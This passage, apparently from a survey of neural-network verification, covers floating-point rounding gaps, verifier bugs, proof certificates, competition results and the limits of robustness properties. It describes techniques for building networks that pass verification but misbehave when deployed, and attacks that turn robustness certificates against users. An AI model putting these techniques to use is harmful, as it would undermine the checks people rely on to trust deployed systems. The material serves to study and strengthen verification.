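How hard a network is to verify depends mostly on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, and how many ReLUs this leaves unstable, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can do. One competition benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and its properties cover the whole square from −2 to 2. Another, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

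Proofs about a controller's entire operating range are realistic if it has only a handful of inputs, but proofs about an image classifier with thousands of inputs are realistic only for small changes to one image at a time. Verified networks can have a few million parameters, especially if their developers used certified training.

For larger networks, memory becomes a problem as well as time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer whose weights took up about 4 GB, and the calculation needed almost 27 GB. Splitting it between two processors halved the memory each one needed. With a different way of sharing the weights, which leaves the bounds unchanged, they completed a proof for the larger of the competition's two CIFAR-100 classifiers (CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes). During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each ReLU took up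 most of the memory, so sharing the weights helps less there.

Verifying a property of all texts is a much more distant goal. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only run the model, without using its internal structure, may have to try every one. It argues that practical verification needs sets of texts with a simple description, such as all texts that fit a pattern, so that a verifier can reason about many at once.

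Researchers can also make the set of inputs small enough to list. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a small circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, for 1,280 listed prompts. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, and replaced some of its attention components with short programs.

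## Does a proof about the idealised network hold for the deployed one?

A statement can be proved for the idealised network and still be false of the deployed one, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Rounding usually changes the outputs of normally trained networks very little. But someone who controls the weights can build a network that, when deployed, behaves quite differently from what a verifier has proved.

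### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Double precision uses 64 bits per number and keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion), but just above that only every second one. The number 2⁵³ + 1 falls into a gap, and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the steps:

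(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Single precision, which uses 32 bits, has the same problem starting at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If a computer calculates from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

A unit in a neural network often adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Neither the mathematical definition of the network nor ONNX, the standard file format for networks, fixes the order of addition. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. How it does so can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. On some systems the order even changes from run to run, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

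Rounding can also make a property false without any long sums. Some networks use SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger input to SoftSign never gives a smaller output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails in single precision. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. When the computer adds 1 to the second input, it rounds the result up, so it divides by a number that is slightly too large.

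### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues write the idealised network as f(x; θ) and the deployed network as r(x; θ, E). E is the environment, meaning everything about the software and hardware that affects the result, including the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that could occur. A property of the deployed network then has this form:

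for every x in X that the machine can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), ψ(z) holds

A verifier is theoretically sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property of the idealised network f, and practically sound if it never does so for a false property of the deployed network r. Most verifiers also use floating point. The more rigorous ones round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which guarantees that the exact output of f lies between the bounds. But the output of r may still lie outside them. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the bounds would still be computed for f.

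Suppose a unit adds the numbers 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, whose exact sum is 2. A verifier that adds them from left to right never rounds, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones separately rounds both of them away and outputs 0, which is outside the bounds. If the verifier had used the machine's order, its bounds would have been 0 and 4.

Szász and colleagues proved that in any environment that uses standard floating point and allows every order of addition, interval bounds miss a possible output for some inputs and orders. CROWN and similar methods have the same problem because they also have to evaluate sums with interval arithmetic.

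Interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed network adds numbers in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. If the order is unknown, a verifier could compute the lower bound with the order that gives the lowest result and the upper bound with the order that gives the highest. But these orders are hard to find. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

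### Networks that behave differently on different machines

To find out how much this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues made five versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that react to the environment they run in. Each version should classify 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and only 0.11% in others.

Two versions are sensitive to precision. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, and the other had the reverse. The remaining three are sensitive to the order of additions. Szász and colleagues ran these three in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. One version failed in five of the eight. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% in batches of one and 98.11% in batches of ten. Another version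 failed in one environment. The last failed in none, although some orders of addition would make it fail.

They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. Three of these used β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. All of the networks can fail, so a practically sound verifier would not have proved any of them robust. None of the ten configurations returned a wrong proof for the version that failed in five environments. Six returned wrong proofs for the version that failed in one environment, and the other four seem to have avoided this by luck. All ten returned wrong proofs for the version that failed in none of the environments, and for a version that fails at a precision the verifier did not use.

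The verifiers were given no information about where the networks would run. Nobody has seen the hardest version fail in a real environment, but Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still catch it, because listing every order of operations that a complex system might use is very hard.

These results also limit the bank's defence against backdoors described earlier, because a robustness proof protects the bank only if it covers the network as the bank will run it.

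### Does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for wrong proofs about networks that nobody had tampered with. The proofs came from a program that calculates in exact fractions and that other researchers had formally proved correct. It uses the Lipschitz method described earlier and requires the right class's lead to be greater than L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Because L is usually set too high, this requirement could leave enough room for rounding errors.

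Murray found wrong proofs for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, an adversarial search found no wrong proofs for any test image.

Murray then changed the networks' weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger. This barely affected accuracy, which fell from 98.40% to 98.33% for the digit classifier. The program still certified that network as robust to small changes to 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but the search showed that at least 24 of these results were wrong. For the other two networks, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the proofs were wrong.

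So rounding rarely matters for ordinary networks at normal radii, but a proof about f can't show whether a given network is ordinary.

Rounding has also caused problems in the annual verification competition, where some properties only barely hold or barely fail. Wu (2025) explained in a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs had violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and the other allowed an error of 10⁻⁶.

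The small tolerance raised the number of incorrect results for one verifier, SobolBox, from 55 to 437, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Inputs that had narrowly failed to violate a property now counted as counterexamples, and they contradicted 382 of SobolBox's proofs. In the overall ranking, only fifth and sixth place changed.

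Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers changed the rules again for 2026 because, if a tolerance loosens the property itself, one verifier can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the looser one. A counterexample must now lie within the input set, with no tolerance. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, any verifier that returned "proved" loses points. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other verifier is penalised.

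This makes the scoring reproducible. But the organisers' own run also involves rounding, so they acknowledge that another implementation could give a different result in borderline cases.

### Which parts of the environment can a proof cover?

Any claim about the chip, library or batch size used to run a network is an empirical premise that needs rechecking whenever the system changes. Researchers have tried several ways to make proofs depend on fewer such premises.

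One option is to fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it exactly. The proof then covers rounding effects, but only for that order, so it might no longer apply after a software update or a change in batch size. A fixed order also prevents the hardware from rearranging sums to save time.

Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, such as 1/1,000. Adding two such numbers needs no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't matter as long as no total gets too large for the format. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising way to achieve soundness in practice. However, developers have to convert the network to a format with a limited range, which can reduce its accuracy.

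### Proofs that allow for any order of addition

A proof can also include a margin large enough for every possible order. Murray does this for proofs based on Lipschitz constants. A deployed network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump even when two inputs are extremely close together. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the idealised network and subtracts separate allowances for rounding:

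lead at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ is the most that rounding can change the lead at x, and E₂ is the most it can change the lead at any input within ε of x. If the inequality holds for every rival class, the deployed network gives the same answer at all of those inputs.

The allowances come from a standard result about floating point. Rounding in a single-precision operation changes the result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, plus a small extra term for numbers extremely close to zero. When a computer adds n products in any order, the total error is at most about n × u times the sum of the products' absolute values. For the 784 pixels of a small image, n × u is about 0.00005. Murray's method carries these errors forward through the layers and checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

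For each of six networks, the table gives the share of test inputs around which the method proved the network robust. The first column of results excludes the effect of rounding in the network, and the second includes it.

| Data set | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
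| CIFAR-10 (colour images) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss from allowing for rounding is small for most of the networks but very large for CIFAR-10. The allowance grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the radius. The network's size is not the cause, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design and lost only about one percentage point.

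The last column shows that measurements can recover much of the loss. Before deployment, Murray ran each network on the same input in both single and double precision and compared the internal values. The measured difference, plus a tiny allowance for rounding in double precision, can replace part of the worst-case estimate.

The method rejected every wrong proof from Murray's earlier experiments and takes milliseconds per input. But it couldn't prove anything for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, n × u is then 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the sum. This is a serious limitation because AI chips often use 16 or even 8 bits to save time and memory.

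The proof also assumes that the machine follows the standard rules for rounding. Some software merges several operations into one or uses special routines for a particular chip, and Murray's theory doesn't yet cover these. Because TensorFlow replaces some extremely small numbers with zero, Murray used simpler code for the experiments and tested whether its arithmetic matched the theory.

### Verifying the program

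Researchers can verify the program that runs the network instead of adding a margin to a proof about the formula. C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, which ONNX files leave partly open. These details can affect results. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C, the known counterexamples to 2 of 208 false properties no longer worked.

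NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a benchmark of 912 C programs, each with a property to check. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight general-purpose software verifiers, mostly in their 2024 versions, had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave a correct result for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and no definite result for the rest.

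The verifiers did much better on small pieces of code. The average verifier was correct for 42% of the programs containing a single layer, but for less than 10% of the programs in every category of complete networks. CBMC gave the most correct results (371) but also gave 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct results and no incorrect ones. Half of the verifiers made at least one error, so a wrong result can come from a fault in the verifier as well as from a gap between the proof and the machine.

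Even C code doesn't fully specify a network's output, because many networks use functions such as exponentials from the standard mathematical library, and different versions of the library can round the results differently. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers the full code of these functions. This reduced the number of errors for some verifiers but made some programs too hard to verify.

### Stating the arithmetic explicitly

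In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach. They define networks in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Users can interpret a network's single definition with exact real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals, so anyone who states a theorem must specify which kind of arithmetic it is about. TorchLean includes a model of single precision that is accurate to the last bit. George and colleagues proved that the model's basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, except in special cases such as numbers too large for the format.

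TorchLean uses the same definition of a network for running it and for verifying it, which also helps with errors unrelated to rounding. Developers usually export a network to another file format before they verify it, and the conversion can change how the network works. For example, it might change how the network treats the edges of an image, or let a language model use words that come later in the text. A valid proof about the converted network might then not hold for the original.

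The main drawback is speed. In one experiment, George and colleagues trained a controller and searched for inputs on which it failed. One stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of single precision, which is roughly 80,000 times as long.

To run faster, TorchLean can call ordinary graphics processor code, which Lean can't check. George and colleagues therefore record as a separate assumption that this code agrees with the formal definition, including on details such as the rounding rule, the order of additions and memory layout. Engineers can test this assumption by comparing outputs, and in future they might prove it for some of the code. They would still need observation to know that a physical chip runs the code correctly, a limit that the philosopher James Fetzer emphasised for program proofs in general.

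## How do we know that the verifier is right?

A verifier is a computer program, so a bug can make it return "proved" for a false property even if its method is sound. In the 2026 verification competition, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one result that the organisers scored as incorrect. Researchers can rely less on the verifier's own code by making it record each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check.

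### Wrong results in the competition

Ladner and colleagues report 1 incorrect result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed verifier, NeuralSAT, and 955 for Agate, an early prototype that came last.

Not all of these were false proofs, because a verifier also lost points if it reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. On the benchmark of text classifiers, Agate lost points for 661 properties, and the winner found valid counterexamples to 662. Agate probably detected real violations but reported them incorrectly. For most of the other verifiers, the published totals don't show which kind of error they made.

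The organisers usually notice a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample, so a verifier can get credit for many results it hasn't proved. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around those with the most extreme outputs, and returns "proved" if its results seem to rule out a violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two errors. Both errors were on a benchmark of image generators, where SobolBox also got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other verifier.

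The results for small vision transformers are also hard to judge. The verifier ACT, which finished tenth overall, got credit for proving all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved only 123. No verifier found a counterexample, so ACT may have a better method for these networks or an undetected bug. On another benchmark, ACT lost points on seven of the eight false properties.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on this benchmark. SoundnessBench includes false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard searches to find. The winner made its only error on SoundnessBench, which its own developers had proposed, and NeuralSAT made eight errors there. Manino and colleagues also established the right answers for their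 912 C programs in advance, for example by testing every possible input. Even a verifier that gets all of these answers right could be wrong about other networks.

### A certifier with three flaws

Some bugs affect only unusual networks, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal them. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a program by Klas Leino and colleagues that uses a Lipschitz constant to certify robustness. If the program underestimates the constant, it can certify answers that are not robust.

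To calculate L, the program estimates how much each layer can stretch a vector. It starts with a random vector, repeatedly applies the layer's weights to it, and divides the result by its length each time to bring the length back to 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. This is normally harmless, but if the weights are very small, the length can be much less than 10⁻⁹. The division then leaves the vector far too short, and the estimate of L is too low.

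Tobler and colleagues exploited this flaw with an ordinary digit classifier that was 98.45% accurate. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last layer. These changes essentially cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. But Leino's program now reported that the network was both correct and robust for 98.42% of the 10,000 test images, within a straight-line distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images, nearly nine in ten.

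The program also certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the slightest change to the input may alter the answer. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs that produce such outputs. Third, rounding could turn L into zero for networks with tiny weights, in which case the program certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each piece of code must achieve and an automatic solver checks that it does. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions. It also uses a different method to calculate the stretch of a layer, because the old method approaches the true value from below and can stop too early even without a bug.

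The new method approaches the true value from above. Suppose a layer doubles one of its two inputs and leaves the other unchanged, so it stretches a vector by at most a factor of 2. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is never less than the maximum stretch, and here it is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24. Multiplying the weight matrix by its own transpose squares the maximum stretch. Applying the same formula to the product and taking another square root gives (4² + 1²)^(1/4) ≈ 2.03. One more round gives about 2.001. The method can stop after any round without underestimating L.

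On a digit classifier trained to be robust, the old program certified 95.76% of the test images and the new one 95.74%. A comparison on networks like this would have shown no sign of the flaws. Calculating L took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour images, but each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

The proof of the new certifier still relies on several standard facts of linear algebra, which Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny as assumptions without proving them there. The proof also concerns the idealised network, which is why Murray could later find wrong results from the same certifier for deployed networks.

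### Proof certificates

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is much larger than this certifier, and its developers keep changing it. Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it. AI may reduce this effort, but developers would still have to update the proof whenever they improved the verifier.

We can check each of the verifier's results instead of the whole program. If the verifier reports a violation, we can check the counterexample. If it reports a proof, it can also produce a proof certificate, a record that a separate, simpler program can check.

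The most developed certificates rely on a result about linear equations and inequalities called the Farkas lemma. Take two conditions that no number can satisfy together, x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. Move everything to one side and add:

x − 1 ≤ 0

2 − x ≤ 0

sum: 1 ≤ 0

The variable cancels and leaves a false statement, so the two conditions contradict each other. According to the Farkas lemma, whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, we can multiply each condition by a suitable number and add them up to get a contradiction. (The multipliers for inequalities can't be negative.) Finding the multipliers may take a long calculation, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

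A network with ReLUs is not linear, so a proof usually needs several cases. The earlier example was y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. If the property is that y stays below 1.5, a counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5. The verifier splits the problem by the sign of x, which fixes the state of both ReLUs.

If x is zero or more, then y = x, and

(x − 1) + (y − x) + (1.5 − y) = 0.5

If x is zero or less, then y = −x, and

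(−1 − x) + (y + x) + (1.5 − y) = 0.5

A counterexample would make every bracket zero or negative, so the sum could not be 0.5. The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for each case, which are all 1 here. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that each leads to a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on why the verifier chose the split or how it found the multipliers.

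The verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can produce certificates like this for larger networks. Each certificate is a tree in which every branching point is a split and every final case has its own multipliers. Marabou writes the linear part of a network as equations of the form "weighted sum = 0", with an upper and a lower limit for every variable. For each final case, the checker multiplies the equations by that case's multipliers, adds them up, and calculates the largest value the total can take within the limits. The equations require the total to be zero, so if its largest possible value is negative, that case has no solution.

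*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) sets two conditions for this approach to work. The checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and there must be strong guarantees that its code is correct. The first checker for Marabou met only the first condition. It was C++ code that used rounded arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues also met the second condition in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra can both run a program and help people prove theorems about it. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution, even if the verifier has bugs. On two benchmarks, the new checker took on average a little under five times as long as the original verification and checking.

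The theorem is about the constraints at the root of the tree. It doesn't show that these constraints correctly describe the network and the property, so an error in translating a network file into constraints could still lead to a false result.

### Smaller certificates and partly verified verifiers

Certificates can be very large because the tree grows with the number of splits. Verifiers also have to switch off some time-saving techniques while they produce certificates.

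*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates for verifiers that replace a network with a smaller, less exact one. Suppose a unit's output always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. The verifier can remove the unit and let the next layer add an unspecified number between 0.8 and 1.2 instead. For each input, the smaller network then has a range of possible outputs, which always includes the original network's output.

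One part of the certificate shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original. Together they prove the property for the original network. Elboher and colleagues expect these certificates to be smaller and faster to produce, but they presented the idea as work in progress and did not measure either improvement.

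Certificates check one result at a time. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that the part of a verifier that divides a set of inputs into smaller boxes always works correctly. If this part lost a box, the verifier could declare a property proved without examining the inputs in that box. Davis and colleagues used Dafny to show that the boxes always cover the original set and that the process eventually stops. They assumed that the external programs examining each box are correct.

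The proof for VERAPAK is about a model of the code that uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK itself runs in Python with rounded arithmetic. Only tests link the model to the program that people run. These tests generated many valid inputs for the Python code and checked whether its outputs satisfied the proved conditions.

### Does it matter who wrote the verifier?

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier, by having an AI agent write the code. The organisers found no errors in its results, but they found 58 in those of nnenum, an older verifier from the same research group. NeuralSAT and Leino's certifier also came from experienced researchers, so human authorship doesn't guarantee that a verifier is right.

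Vibecheck's record is better evidence, but it is easy to overestimate. Most of its proofs were of properties for which nobody had a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a mistake. The 1,182 properties for which the winner found counterexamples are a better test. As far as the scoring shows, Vibecheck declared none of these proved. If they were a random sample of false properties, the zero-failure bound would put its rate of false proofs on such properties below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence.

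But the sample contained only properties whose counterexamples a verifier could find, and a false proof does the most harm when nobody can find the counterexample. The benchmarks were also public before the teams submitted their verifiers, so they could find and fix their verifiers' errors on those benchmarks beforehand. Both problems apply to every verifier in the competition.

In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) compares methods by the evidence they produce. Formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs, while AI agents produce counterexamples and explanations, which they sometimes make up. An agent that writes a verifier can combine the two by making the verifier output certificates. The verifier's author and competition record would then matter much less, because a correct checker would reject any invalid certificate. The 2026 competition did not require certificates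 for proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Who checks the checker?

The checker is a program too. To trust the one in Imandra, people also have to trust the compiler, the processor that runs the checker, and Imandra itself. They could verify each of these, but only with more software running on more hardware, so they would always have to trust something they hadn't verified.

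A small checker still helps, because a false proof can get through only if both the verifier and the checker fail. Suppose one in 1,000 of the verifier's proofs is false, and the checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the certificates for false proofs. If the errors are unrelated, only one proof in a million will be false and get through. This calculation doesn't hold against an opponent who knows of a flaw in the checker, since they could write a certificate to exploit it. A proof that the checker's code is correct protects against this too, as long as the software and hardware it runs on work.

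A small checker is also easier to examine. One person can read it, and others can write their own versions and compare the results. These versions may share some mistakes, as the 27 versions of one program described earlier did. But a checker that only multiplies, adds and compares exact fractions has far fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed than a verifier with several methods for calculating bounds and choosing splits.

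The remaining evidence comes from observation. People have read the code and the theorem about it, the compiler has worked on many other programs, and different machines give the same result for the same certificate. Mathematicians who accept computer-checked proofs rely on similar evidence. It is still inductive, but it is much stronger than a test record for a single network. Compilers and processors do the same basic operations across a wide range of programs, so a fault in them has many chances to show up. A neural network's test results are mainly evidence about that network on inputs like those tested.

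## Does the proved property capture the behaviour people care about?

A verifier proves a statement about a network's numerical inputs and outputs, but people want to know whether a car will brake for pedestrians or an aircraft will avoid a collision. The proof supports those practical claims only if certain assumptions about the world hold, and a verifier can't check them. In the field's best-known example, researchers proved most of the properties they checked, but the networks could still steer one aircraft into the path of another.

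### Replacing a concept with examples and a distance

Nobody can write a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network. It is also hard to define which inputs the network should handle. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network receives in use are usually a small part of all possible inputs and in most cases have no precise mathematical definition.

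Local robustness around labelled examples avoids both problems. It uses labels in place of the formula, and a maximum distance from each example in place of the idea that an altered image still shows the same thing. A proof of this property supports a claim about pedestrians only if three empirical premises are true: the labels are right, no change within that distance alters what the image shows, and the disturbances that occur in use stay within it.

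The labels are rarely a problem for simple images, but the other two premises are less secure. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues asked 40 people to classify handwritten digits. For 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone who saw the image gave the same label, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

### Changes that alter the right answer

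Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits to make people see a different number, while changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this limit, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and a black background can brighten to 0.4. A program altered 100 digits by making each more like the closest training image of a different number. At least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 37 of them. One of the researchers altered digits by hand, which worked for 88% of the images.

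They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. It gave the original label to 96 of the program's 100 altered digits, but its labels matched people's on only 63. On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The proofs about this network are correct, but the property they establish makes some of these mistakes unavoidable. If the network's answer stays the same everywhere within the radius but the right answer does not, the network must be wrong somewhere within it. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no network could be locally robust around both a 3 and a 5.

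A smaller radius avoids this problem but also excludes harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird, and the other has random noise too faint to notice. The two versions are equally far from the original in straight-line distance. The network's answer should change for the pineapple and stay the same for the noise, but any radius includes either both images or neither.

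A better measure of distance would have to place every image of a pedestrian closer to all other such images than to any image without a pedestrian. Anyone who had this measure could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example, so building the measure is as hard as classifying the images.

Making a network more robust can make this kind of mistake more common. People relabelled digits that the program had altered. An ordinary network agreed with their labels 51% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

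These results matter less at the radii researchers now use for colour images. The certified networks in the 2026 verification competition had radii between 1/255 and 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about small colour images, so changes up to 8/255 probably preserve the meaning of most images. But a radius that small leaves out most of the ways two photographs of the same object can differ.

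### Certificates for wrong answers

Some classifiers give a robustness certificate with each answer, stating a radius within which the answer would not change. A user might take a large radius as a sign that the answer is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed how an attacker can exploit this.

Ghiasi and colleagues allowed larger changes to the image than most adversarial searches, but kept them smooth and similar across the three colour channels. Parts of the image became lighter or darker, and the result still looked natural. One of the classifiers they attacked takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, and certifies a larger radius when more of the copies agree. They therefore searched for an image whose noisy copies would nearly all be assigned to the same wrong class.

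With a medium level of noise, the average radius on small colour images was 0.65 for the altered, misclassified images and 0.47 for natural ones. The attack was less effective on larger photographs, where the average radius at the highest noise level was 0.64 for altered images and 1.04 for natural ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained to have good interval bounds at a radius of 8/255. On average, nine small networks of this type gave a wrong answer with a certificate for 33% of the altered images, but a right answer with a certificate for only 28% of natural images.

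All of these certificates can be true, because they only guarantee that nearby images get the same answer. The attacker has moved the image beyond the radius that protected the original, and the new certificate covers the area around the altered image. Certificates around labelled test images don't have this weakness, because someone has checked the answer at the centre, but nobody has done that for the images a network classifies in use.

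Attackers can also use certificates to search more efficiently, since a certificate shows how far they have to move an image before its class can change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes such an attack. It found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The aircraft networks in earlier sections belong to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the best advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks, totalling less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It scores five options ("clear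 of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, each on the networks it applied to. The other aircraft is called the intruder.

| | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 |
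| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 |
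| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timed out for 1 |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | proved for 1 |
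| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (on a different network from property 6) | proved for 1 |

Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the property itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which turned out to be acceptable.

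Property 3, as defined, covers very few head-on encounters, although it sounds like a guarantee against head-on collisions. It applies only when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, even the strongest turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. A near mid-air collision is any approach within 500 feet without vertical separation, so two aircraft at the same altitude will have one whatever the network advises.

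### The same networks in flight

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of a network. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice would prevent collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the compressed system would prevent collisions under very favourable assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

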